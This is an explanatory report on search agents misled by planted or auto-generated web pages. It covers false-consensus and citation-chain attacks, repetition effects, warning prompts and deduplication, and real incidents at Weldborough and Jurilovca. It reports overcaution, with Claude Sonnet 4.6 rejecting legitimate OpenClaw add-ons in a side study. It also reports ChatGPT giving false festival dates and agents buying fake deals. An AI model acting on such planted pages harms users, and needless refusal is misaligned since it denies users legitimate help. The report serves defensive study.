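The main measure, *attack success rate*, is the share of cases in which the agent's answer recommended the brand. A recommendation counted even if it came with a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a professional. None of the 572 clean runs recommended the brand, so the planted pages must have caused the successes. Across all six manipulations, the rate averaged 13.4%. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.0%) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.8%), and highest for Gemini 3 Flash (31.4%).

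An attack can fail by this measure and still affect the answer. *Output shift* measures how far an answer is from a reference answer towards the promoted claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the failed citation-chain cases, the answer scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's clean answer. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had shifts of that size in eight of its 264 manipulated cases.

A third measure, *stealth*, is how credible a judge model finds an answer when it doesn't know whether the results were manipulated. Answers that recommended the brand averaged 0.39, compared with 0.79 for the rest. The answering models were worse at noticing the problem. On consumer IT requests, they rated their own corrupted answers 0.61, while the outside judge rated the same answers 0.30. An agent that checks its own draft would probably miss much of the damage.

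False snippets misled agents in only seven of 572 cases. This is evidence against the common worry that false snippets are an easy way to mislead agents, which read far more snippets than pages. But these agents also received the page's neutral text and could compare it with the snippet, which an agent that sees only snippets can't do. The result also doesn't cover pages whose text repeats the snippet's claim, as the text of a metadata-only page usually would.

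### One page or three

Chen and colleagues tested whether agreement itself mattered by varying the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. It recommended the brand in 39% of cases with one page from the false-consensus set, 55% with two, and 77% with three. Repeating the forged-authority page two or three times had little effect. The pages' position in the results made no significant difference.

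These percentages come from 44 requests, and the same three-page condition gave 72.7% in the main experiment, so a difference of a few points means little. The rise from 39% to 77% is much too large to dismiss that way, but its cause is less certain because the added pages (a review, a forum thread and a news article) differed in type as well as number. The test of repetition used only the forged-authority page, so it doesn't show whether copies of a forum post would also have had little effect.

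The main experiment gives a rough idea of whether other models respond in the same way. Ten of the 13 had a higher success rate with the three agreeing pages than with the single forged authority, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lower one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at zero. Most of the average increase came from the three Gemini models, which rose from 23.5% to 56.8%, while the other ten rose only from 11.4% to 15.2%. The two conditions also differ in the type of page, so the increase may not be due to the number of pages alone.

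The citation chain is more worrying because its pages openly depend on each other. An agent that discounted shared origins would give the review and the forum post little extra weight. Yet for all ten models outside the Gemini family, the chain worked at least as well as the three pages that didn't cite each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they endorse an unfamiliar brand.

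The models that resisted best seem to have done so for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per case, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on what it had learned in training. False consensus succeeded in about 40% of legal and consumer IT cases but about 10% of health and finance cases, perhaps because models have learned more standard advice on those last two subjects.

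Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search* describes a similar result, in which several fake pages outweighed one reliable source. The article is unsigned and doesn't name the developer or link to the benchmark, so its agreement with Chen and colleagues adds no evidence until someone can trace the test.

### Repetition without new sources

Other experiments found that plain repetition can have a large effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Each fact came in a small table, so that writing style couldn't influence the choice. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of choosing answer $A$:

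$$SP = \Pr(A \mid \text{sources named}) - \Pr(A \mid \text{sources not named})$$

Here $SP$ is source preference. A positive average over many conflicts means that the models favour the type of source behind $A$. The 13 models ranked source types similarly, with government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a fact with a named source over one without, and a newspaper with a larger circulation over one with a smaller circulation.

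Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users in three ways:

| What the model saw against the government's table | Average change in source preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | The users |
| The same table twice from one user | 30.0 points | The user |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | The government |

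The single table naming two users hardly influenced the models, but the two separate tables did, and a second copy from the same user changed the outcome. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of users.

These models were small or medium-sized, the newest from the 2025 Gemma 3 family, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. That may be why repetition affected them much more than it affected Gemini 3 Flash, which was writing a recommendation from ten search results.

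A later experiment helps reconcile the two findings. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models almost never accepted a claim without a supporting report. The researchers varied the number, wording and outlets of the reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
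|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of 80 false claims that the model accepted. The two small models accepted far more claims when identical text appeared under three outlets' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. This fits the result for Gemini 3 Flash, where adding different pages had a much larger effect than repeating the same page. Some models seem to discount an exact copy but not a rewritten one.

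More copies did not always increase acceptance. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten identical reports than with three. Phi4 also accepted only 55% of the claims when identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, compared with 90% for three invented outlets. It may have treated matching text from rival outlets as suspicious.

Copying is common enough for this to matter outside the laboratory. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. They regard this as a minimum, because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the copies they labelled were agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or licensed material.

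### Recognising a shared source and allowing for it

An agent can recognise that two reports share an origin and still treat them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often produces several. On each of three topics, GPT-5.5 saw an initial paper and two later ones, and in all ten attempts it identified which later paper came from a separate trial. In separate calls, the researchers added the later paper from the original trial and asked for an overall judgment. GPT-5.5 marked that paper as independent corroboration all five times on every topic.

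An instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five GPT-5.5 calls to none on two further topics, and the model still gave credit to papers from separate trials. This is encouraging, but the prompt supplied the trial identifiers, the test covered few topics, and the smaller models had mixed results.

Models also differ in how much independence affects their decisions. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented disputes and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7, so newer models are not necessarily more sensitive to independence. GPT-6 Sol did respond fully to past accuracy, another good reason to trust a source, and switched sides every time the researchers swapped the two sources' records. The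 disputes had no correct answer, so these figures measure influence rather than error.

Full information makes the task much easier. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four recent models three reports from each of two sources and asked for the probability that a hidden value was 1. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source tended to be right or wrong together, which was enough to calculate the exact answer. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without any advice.

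The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed it, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044 because they discarded useful evidence. That increase corresponds to missing the correct probability by about 21 percentage points. But the instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when each source's later reports only repeated its first, because that model had been giving the repeats too much weight.

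Reports with a shared source of error often fall between a copy and an independent witness. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for the simplest case, in which the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then $k$ sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than two. Three guests who all arrived at a hotel by the same side door are a case of this kind. Counting them as one witness undervalues them, since each may have noticed something different, and counting them as three overvalues them. A browsing agent would have to guess the correlation, which Shao and colleagues' models could read in the prompt.

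Requiring several agents to agree doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both under a majority vote and when a judge model reviewed the original material.

### Warnings, filters and over-caution

Chen and colleagues tried a warning prompt, based on guidance from the software security organisation OWASP, on three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt ranked kinds of evidence, told the agent to treat all web content as potentially hostile, and required it to have two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The table gives success rates without and with the warning.

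| Model | All six manipulations | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

The warning lowered the overall rate by 7 to 11 points, but Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the brand in more than half of the false-consensus cases. The requirement for two or three independent sources may partly explain this, since three planted pages appear to meet it. Running the models inside the agent OpenClaw reduced the success of forged authority on DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 but raised it from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash.

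Schuster and colleagues also tried telling models that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This reduced the effect of repetition but seldom restored the original ranking of sources. They got better results by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. The effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media sources then fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

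Another approach is to remove the copies before the model sees them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues grouped copies automatically and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. The four models tested accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies, and no more than 4.2 points fewer of the truths. But the software matched wording, and it failed to link the originals to any of 600 versions rewritten by language models.

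Labelling the copies can make a model too cautious. When three identical reports carried a note that they came from a single wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false. With one unlabelled report, it had accepted 64% of the false claims. Three reports from one source should count as one source, but the note led the model to reject the claims altogether. The same note had little effect on Phi4.

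In a side study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every manipulation, was overcautious. They asked models for advice on add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations where a mistake would have serious consequences. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten. With three planted pages promoting an invented add-on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the add-on, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten cases and supplied the install command.

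Claude's false rejections depended on the stakes and the product. They disappeared in four milder versions of the tasks, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, although three of those answers were still unhelpful. Claude also made none in 11 clean tests with other products. Chen and colleagues didn't measure false rejection in the main experiment, so Claude's 0.0% there doesn't show that it could tell good brands from invented ones.

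GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that agents can't rely on prior knowledge when they know few real alternatives. The model almost never recommended an invented brand in the main experiment, where it would have known established password managers or diabetes treatments. It probably knew of few add-ons, and it accepted nearly any that three pages supported. Small guesthouses are more like the add-ons, because an agent probably knows of few.

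### Pages that agree by accident

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines two sources as independent if they trace back to separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews or measurements. Three pages generated from a hotel's name don't trace back to any such act, yet they can have different URLs, layouts and wording, and they needn't cite one another. On the surface they resemble the false-consensus pages that were so effective at misleading Gemini 3 Flash, and the differently worded reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro always accepted.

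Such pages agree because their generators had the same metadata and learned from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Better generators might therefore produce pages that agree more, even on details that none of the generators could know.

Agreement among the pages may be more persuasive to the agent because it is also a language model. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts a source's error more often when the error matches an answer it already finds plausible. If most hotels of a certain kind have level entrances, both the generators and the agent are likely to guess that this one does. The agent would then treat pages that repeat its own guess as confirmation.

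Deliberate attacks differ from accidental agreement in several ways, some of which make them look more dangerous. An attacker ensures that every page contains the same claim. If three generators each independently write "yes" 80% of the time, as in the hotel example, all three pages will contain "yes" only 51% of the time. In most other cases the agent would see a disagreement that might prompt it to look further. Many metadata-only pages are also too vague to agree on anything, and they contain stray spaces and repeated filler that no human reviewer has removed.

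Other differences make accidental agreement harder for an agent to resist. Chen and colleagues left at least seven real results alongside the planted pages, while a small guesthouse may have no first-hand page. Their planted pages also promoted an unfamiliar brand, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reason to suspect coordination. Three pages that describe an entrance as step-free aren't obviously promotional, and the claim is ordinary.

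Tracing copies wouldn't expose pages generated separately from the same title. Metales and colleagues treat sources that agree on a falsehood without copying each other as a separate problem, which they call *collusion*. In their simulation, removing copies made no difference to collusion because there were no copies to remove. Separately generated pages raise the same difficulty, even though nobody has colluded.

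## What goes wrong when an agent acts on such a page?

An agent that believes a page may then plan a trip, pay a shop or install software. By late 2026 there were reports of wasted journeys and of agents buying fake deals, but none traced a loss from a metadata-only page, through an agent, to the person who bore it. Whether an agent should act depends on how strongly it believes the page, how much harm a mistake would do and how likely it is that the mistake could be undone. Sometimes an easy check is better than either acting or giving up.

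### The hot springs at Weldborough

In July 2025 Tasmania Tours, an Australian travel company, published an article on its website called "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026". It listed Weldborough Hot Springs, in a former tin-mining village in the north-east of the island. Weldborough has a cold river but has never had hot springs. Saueurs recounts in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to look for them. Local businesses reportedly had repeated calls and visits from confused travellers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026).

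Scott Hennessy, the company's owner, said an outside marketing firm had used AI. The company normally reviewed posts before publishing them, but some went online by mistake while Hennessy was abroad. It is unclear what information the generator was given. The list's title may have caused the error, because a generator told to find seven hot springs in Tasmania has to produce seven, even if there are fewer. Another entry was Liaweenee, which the article called the coldest place in Australia.

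Generators seldom invent their titles, so a page's existence is normally some evidence that its subject exists. But this page's title named only a kind of place, and the made-up content was in the list below it. The wording was little help in spotting it, because "peaceful escape" could describe any hot spring.

It is also unclear how the drivers found the article. They may have read it themselves, without an agent. The company has since deleted the page, but *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) drew on screenshots of it. Deletion may not protect agents immediately, since a fetching tool can return a stored copy.

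Chatbots can also cause trouble by getting details wrong about real places. Saueurs mentions two travellers who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike in Japan and got stuck on the mountain in the dark because it had given them the wrong hours for the ropeway down. The ropeway's operator could have corrected the hours.

### The festival at Jurilovca

An AI assistant certainly played a part in the second case. Over the weekend of 5–6 September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived in Jurilovca, a village in Romania's Danube Delta region, for a fish soup festival that the town hall was not holding. According to Maszol's *Bedőltek a ChatGPT-nek* (2026), several visitors told the mayor, Eugen Ion, that they had got their information from AI. When the town hall asked ChatGPT about the festival, it answered that the event would take place on 4–5 September.

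Travel agencies had already spread the error. In *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival*, Brumă (2026) quotes Ion as saying that agencies had been advertising trips on social media since early summer, with dates from late August to mid-September. None of them had phoned the town hall. When the town hall challenged them, some apologised, while others insisted that the festival was on, citing the internet. Nobody seems to have counted how many visitors relied on ChatGPT rather than on an agency's poster.

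We don't know what ChatGPT relied on. When Ion asked, it replied that many platforms automatically create event pages, with names like "Jurilovca Fish Soup Festival 2026", to sell trips to the Danube Delta. It said it had taken those pages as confirmation and overlooked the lack of an official announcement. If that is right, the pages were probably metadata-only, made from the festival's name and a new year. But a model's later explanation is not a record of what it read, and ChatGPT could have produced both this explanation and its original answer because they sounded plausible.

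Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026) gives a different account, in which ChatGPT gave the dates of the previous year's festival, 4–5 September 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a June report by the news agency Agerpres (2026) that Jurilovca had suspended the festival in 2025 for lack of money. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) says only that the agencies "probably" misled the AI. A list of the web addresses ChatGPT consulted would settle the question or show that it never searched.

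Generated pages about Jurilovca exist. TripOffice, for example, has an "AI-tour guide" to the village with a list of "Randomly Asked Questions". One question is whether the village has any traditional festivals, and the answer given is yes, the Fishermen's Festival. There is no evidence that any assistant used this page.

The story has also gained details as it spread. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, blames "ChatGPT and other AI systems", but the press reports name only ChatGPT. The entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, also puts the number of visitors in the thousands, as Europa FM does, while Brumă puts it in the hundreds. The harm seems to have been modest, since Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports that many visitors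 stayed in Jurilovca anyway.

Ion argued that the town hall always announces such a large event, so no announcement meant no festival. This reasoning is sound, but a search agent can easily miss it because a search returns only pages that exist. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a festival at 0.8, and the town hall would have announced a real one by this date 95% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which lowers the agent's belief to 0.17. The agent may also have been able to find an explicit denial, since Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) reports that the local authorities had announced that the festival would not take place.

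### Fake shops and malicious code

Most of the evidence about purchases concerns fraud, which is a different problem from empty filler. TechSpot describes clones of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping answers. The clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. A cloned site lies about who is selling, though much of its product information may be accurate because it comes from the real site. The publisher of a metadata-only page may be honest about who it is and still not know whether the hotel has steps.

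An agent therefore needs different checks for fraudulent pages and auto-generated ones. Checking the seller's identity would expose a cloned shop but not a generated FAQ on a reputable travel site. Mistaking fraud for a real page is also worse for the user, because the publisher profits from the mistake, whereas a generator's guess is sometimes right.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a test by the company Podqi that The Verge had reported. Podqi asked three assistants about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy the brand or what its regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The assistants recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that showed one, showed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. Results were worst for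 smaller brands, probably because there are fewer genuine pages about them to compete with the risky ones. "Risky" covered sellers of knock-offs as well as sites posing as real retailers, so these percentages are not rates of outright theft.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* uses a stricter definition and reports a lower figure, with malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers from four assistants about the login pages of banks and retailers. Netcraft is a security company that advises brands to monitor for such scams, so it has an interest in the result. The brands tested were also among the world's largest, which should have made the right page easier to find.

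Those assistants only showed links. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports an experiment Manic ran for No Hacks, in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an "obviously fake" deal in 37% of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time. Opus's result is more impressive if it also bought genuine deals when it should have.

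Another test gives some evidence that at least one model can tell an invented company from real ones. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes simulated search results with one invented company among five real competitors. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94–100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently called it unverifiable and explained the omission. ConsumerAffairs' interviewee works in digital PR at the agency Fractl, which could benefit if companies worry about how AI presents them.

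Coding agents face a similar risk, and they can install what they find. The AIR Research Lab sent 4,719 coding queries to eight search services, including Brave, Exa and Perplexity, and checked over 282,000 results. The queries were about ordinary tasks, such as fixing errors and installing packages, and none asked for anything malicious. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 534 searches returned content already known to be malicious, which is about 1.4% if every query went to every service. Rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

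The risk grows over a long task. At 1.4% per search, an agent that made 20 searches would have a 25% chance of encountering known malicious content at least once, if the searches were independent. The true chance is probably lower, because searches within a task tend to be similar, which would make the bad results cluster.

Attackers deliberately made pages that imitated a package's name or documentation. They also re-registered abandoned domains that still ranked well and filled them with malicious content. One page, designed to rank first for queries about cryptocurrency projects, linked to a repository that led to malware.

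AIR measured what the services returned, not whether agents installed it. The earlier result in which GPT-5.4-mini gave the install command for an invented add-on suggests that some agents would. AIR wrote the queries itself, basing them on the 850 recorded coding sessions with the most searching, although Faisal calls them real. It has not released the queries or its scanner. AIR is the research arm of AIR Security, which presumably benefits when developers worry about search results.

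### When a booking is worth the risk

In the hotel example, three metadata-only pages left the true chance of a step-free entrance at 0.6, while an agent that counted them as independent evidence believed 0.976. Suppose that a correct booking is worth €40 to a traveller who uses a wheelchair and that arriving to find steps costs €200. Not booking is worth nothing either way. With belief $p$, gain $G$ and loss $L$, the expected value of booking is

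$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L} = \frac{200}{240} = 0.833$$

An agent that believes the probability is 0.976 expects to gain €34 by booking, so it books. If the probability is actually 0.6, its user loses €56 on average.

The agent could also phone the hotel. Suppose the call costs €5, including the agent's time and any charge, and establishes whether the entrance is step-free. The agent then books only if it is, for an expected gain of $0.6 \times 40 - 5$, or €19. The call is therefore worthwhile, even though the agent should refuse to book without it.

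| Agent's belief | Where the belief comes from | Book at once | Call first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Metadata alone | −€56.0 | €19.0 |
| 0.82 | The listing's "accessible" tag | −€3.6 | €27.7 |
| 0.93 | One first-hand page | €23.4 | €32.2 |
| 0.976 | Three metadata-only pages, wrongly counted as independent | €34.2 | €34.0 |

The values in the table are what the agent would expect if its belief were right. In the last row, calling looks slightly worse than booking at once. The agent's overconfidence therefore makes a bad booking look good and the call that would have prevented it look like a waste of money.

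There is a general formula for the most that an agent should pay for a decisive answer:

$$\min\big(pG,\ (1-p)L\big)$$

If the agent would otherwise stay away, the answer is worth $pG$, because a yes has probability $p$ and earns $G$. If it would otherwise book, the answer is worth $(1-p)L$, because a no has probability $1-p$ and saves $L$. When $p$ is 0.6, the answer is worth €24. When $p$ is 0.976, it appears to be worth €4.80, slightly less than the call costs. The answer is worth most, about €33, at the threshold where the agent is indifferent between booking and staying away.

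Most checks are less decisive. Suppose that the agent can find a guest's report, which is right nine times in ten, and books only if it says yes. That is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 40 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 200 = 13.6$$

So a free report from a guest is worth less than a €5 call that settles the matter, but still much more than nothing. If the person who answers the phone is no more reliable than the guest, the call is worth €8.60. Reading a fourth metadata-only page is worth nothing because it should not change the decision.

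### Undoing a mistake

A reversible action needs less certainty because $L$ is smaller. If the agent can cancel the room with only €10 of trouble, the threshold falls from 0.833 to 0.2, and booking at 0.6 is worth €20 on average. The agent can reserve the room first, in case it sells out, and phone afterwards.

But a right to cancel only helps someone who discovers the mistake in time. A traveller who finds out at the front door loses €200 even if the hotel refunds the room. With these numbers, booking at 0.6 breaks even only if there is a 74% chance of discovering the mistake before the deadline. An agent that books and never checks makes a reversible action irreversible. The visitors to Jurilovca could have cancelled at any time until they set off, but most had no reason to.

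Installing software is at the other extreme. Suppose that a package saves €10 of work if it is genuine, and that a malicious one steals passwords and costs €10,000. The threshold is then 0.999. An agent that is 99% sure should not install the package, since it would lose about €90 on average. Comparing the package's name with the project's official page takes seconds and could prevent the €10,000 loss. The agent can also reduce the loss by running the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords or private files. If a malicious package then wastes only €5 of work, the threshold falls to 0.33. This protection ends when the agent copies the code to a machine that does hold passwords.

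The right decision also depends on the user. For a traveller who merely prefers to avoid steps, a wrong booking might cost €20, so the same €40 gain would justify booking at a probability of 0.6. An agent that hasn't been told its user needs a wheelchair could apply the formula correctly and still book the wrong hotel. Asking the user how much the entrance matters can therefore be more useful than another search.

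Asking the user to approve the booking is a weaker safeguard. If the agent presents the hotel as step-free, the user has no reason to object. The request would help more if the agent explained that three websites list it as step-free but that it had found no report from the hotel or a guest.

All these calculations start from the agent's belief, which the pages may have distorted. The agent can partly protect itself by calculating the value of booking with its current belief, then again as if the pages were worthless. In the hotel case, it should book according to the first calculation but not the second. The decision then depends entirely on the pages, so the agent should call, even though by its own calculation the call is not quite worth making.

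This rule would also make the agent phone after reading a reliable first-hand page, but the call costs only €5. Where no cheap check exists, the same caution could lead the agent to wrongly reject such a page. An agent that doesn't trust a guest's report enough to book gives up €23 on average.

Checks can also burden people other than the user. An agent can make a call in a few seconds, but a receptionist has to spend time answering it, and a small guesthouse could get hundreds of these calls. The businesses in Weldborough were already answering calls about springs that didn't exist. When many people are likely to have the same question, a notice from whoever is responsible for the subject takes less of everyone's time than separate calls, but agents have to look for it.

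## Which checks can expose a page written without access to its subject?

An agent can examine the page or find out who made it. Checks on the page expose filler well but can miss an invented detail. Checks on the source work best against sites that hide who runs them, and worst against generated text on a site that has earned its good reputation. Exposing a page doesn't answer the agent's question. An agent that correctly dismisses a metadata-only page about the hotel goes back to a belief of 0.6, and it still has to find out about the entrance from the primary source.

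### Would the text fit another title?

The simplest check is to replace the subject's name with another and read the page again. Suppose a page about the Sea View Guesthouse mentions a warm welcome, comfortable rooms and a good base for exploring the area. All of this is just as likely to be true of the Forest Lodge, so the description can't help anyone choose between the two. A model can run this check by judging whether each sentence would probably be true of the substitute too.

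The substitute should be similar to the real subject. The FAQ on *The Problem With Video Essays* would fit even a page about a mortgage, but few generated pages are that empty. "Comfortable rooms" doesn't fit a mortgage, yet it gives no information specific to this guesthouse. An agent choosing between guesthouses should swap in another of the same size and price, preferably in the same town.

This check can flag a genuine review and pass a generated one. A guest who stayed at the Sea View may write only that the rooms were comfortable, which could equally describe the Forest Lodge. A generator given only the name "Sea View" may write that the guesthouse overlooks the sea, which doesn't fit the Forest Lodge.

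### What would a model write from the metadata alone?

To catch text that depends on the title, the agent can compare the page with pages generated only from metadata. It gives a model the guesthouse's name, address and star rating, asks for ten pages in the same format and counts how often each claim appears. Most of them would probably mention the sea view. If eight of the ten also describe the entrance as step-free, the model makes that claim by default, and the agent should give it little weight when it appears on the real page.

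A single match proves little, because guests often report ordinary things. In the hotel example, a generator wrote "yes" 80% of the time and a first-hand author 58% of the time, averaged over hotels with and without steps. A quarter of the pages were first-hand, and one "yes" lowered the chance that a page was first-hand only from 25% to 19%. Now suppose a page contains ten independent answers, each with these same rates of "yes".

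| Answers on the page | Chance that the page is first-hand |
|---|---|
| 10 yes | 1% |
| 8 yes, 2 no (typical of a generator) | 10% |
| 6 yes, 4 no (typical of a first-hand author) | 48% |
| 4 yes, 6 no | 89% |

Ten answers can be enough to show that a page is almost certainly not first-hand. But a typical first-hand page still gets only a 50% probability of being first-hand, partly because such pages were a minority to begin with.

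The comparison also assumes that the agent's model had the same metadata as the generator. If the generator had an "accessible" tag that the agent lacks, the generated page will differ from the imitations and look first-hand. The comparison takes a moderate amount of work, since the agent can reuse one batch of imitations for every page about the same guesthouse. An AI-text detector can't replace it, because even an error-free detector would show only whether a machine wrote the page.

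### Details that the metadata could not supply

The remaining claims are ones that the imitations seldom contain. For example, a page might mention a stuffed pike above a hotel's reception desk. Nothing in the hotel's name or star rating suggests a pike, but language models easily invent such details, so this one is weak evidence of access until the agent confirms it.

The best detail to confirm is one that would be hard to guess. Suppose a page about a hotel has a 25% chance of being first-hand, and first-hand pages get their details right 90% of the time. If the page mentions a pike, which a generator would get right 5% of the time, finding the pike in the hotel's photographs raises the chance that the page is first-hand to 86%. If the detail is free Wi-Fi, which a generator might get right 60% of the time, confirming it raises the chance only to 33%.

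Once the agent has confirmed the pike, a yes about the entrance on the same page raises its belief to 0.87, just above the 0.833 at which booking became worthwhile in the earlier example. When the agent couldn't tell what kind of page it had, the same answer raised its belief to 0.66. The check is most useful when the agent can see part of the subject but not the part it needs, as when the photographs show the reception desk but not the front door.

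A confirmed detail is evidence only about the passage it comes from. On Physics Forums, a real discussion among members appeared above an FAQ whose generator apparently hadn't read the discussion. An agent could have confirmed many details from the discussion without learning whether the FAQ was reliable. It should therefore check a detail from the same passage as the claim it wants to use.

### A formula for dependence on the subject

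The comparison with metadata can also produce a number. The formula below is a proposal that follows from the independence argument, and its cut-offs would have to come from testing. Let $S$ now stand for the whole subject, such as the full text of a paper, while $M$ is the metadata, $P$ the page and $n$ the number of words on it. The gain per word is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\log_2 \Pr(P \mid M, S) - \log_2 \Pr(P \mid M)\Big]$$

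A language model can supply both probabilities, because it assigns a probability to each next word. A researcher runs the model over the page twice, once with only the metadata in its context and once with the subject added. Each time, the researcher sums the base-2 logarithms of the word probabilities, so the difference between the two sums is in bits.

If a page was generated from metadata alone, its probability is the same with or without the subject, so the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. Averaged over many subjects and their pages, the bracket equals $I(S;P \mid M)$, the information a page adds about its subject for a reader who already has the metadata. Both results are exact only for the true probabilities. The scoring model isn't the generator, and when given the subject it will assign lower probability to pages that don't match it, so metadata-only pages will tend to score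 somewhat below zero.

Take a page about Chen and colleagues' paper, with the abstract as metadata. The probabilities here are invented.

| Text on the page | Probability given the abstract | Probability given the full paper | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "44 queries" (correct) | 0.002 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| "many queries" (vague) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "60 queries" (invented, and the paper contradicts it) | 0.002 | 0.0001 | −4.3 |
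| "over two rainy weeks" (invented, and the paper is silent) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

If the paper changes only the probability of "44 queries" in a 16-word sentence, the gain averages half a bit per word.

*Invented details* get misleading scores when the subject doesn't mention them. The rainy weeks score zero, like the vague phrase, although a reader would take them as a sign of inside knowledge. A true remark can score zero for the same reason. If the researcher uses a hotel's official listing as $S$, and the listing doesn't mention the pike, a guest's real pike and a generator's invented one get the same score. An invented number can also be right by luck and score the full eight bits, so one high-scoring detail shouldn't be taken as proof that the writer had access to the subject.

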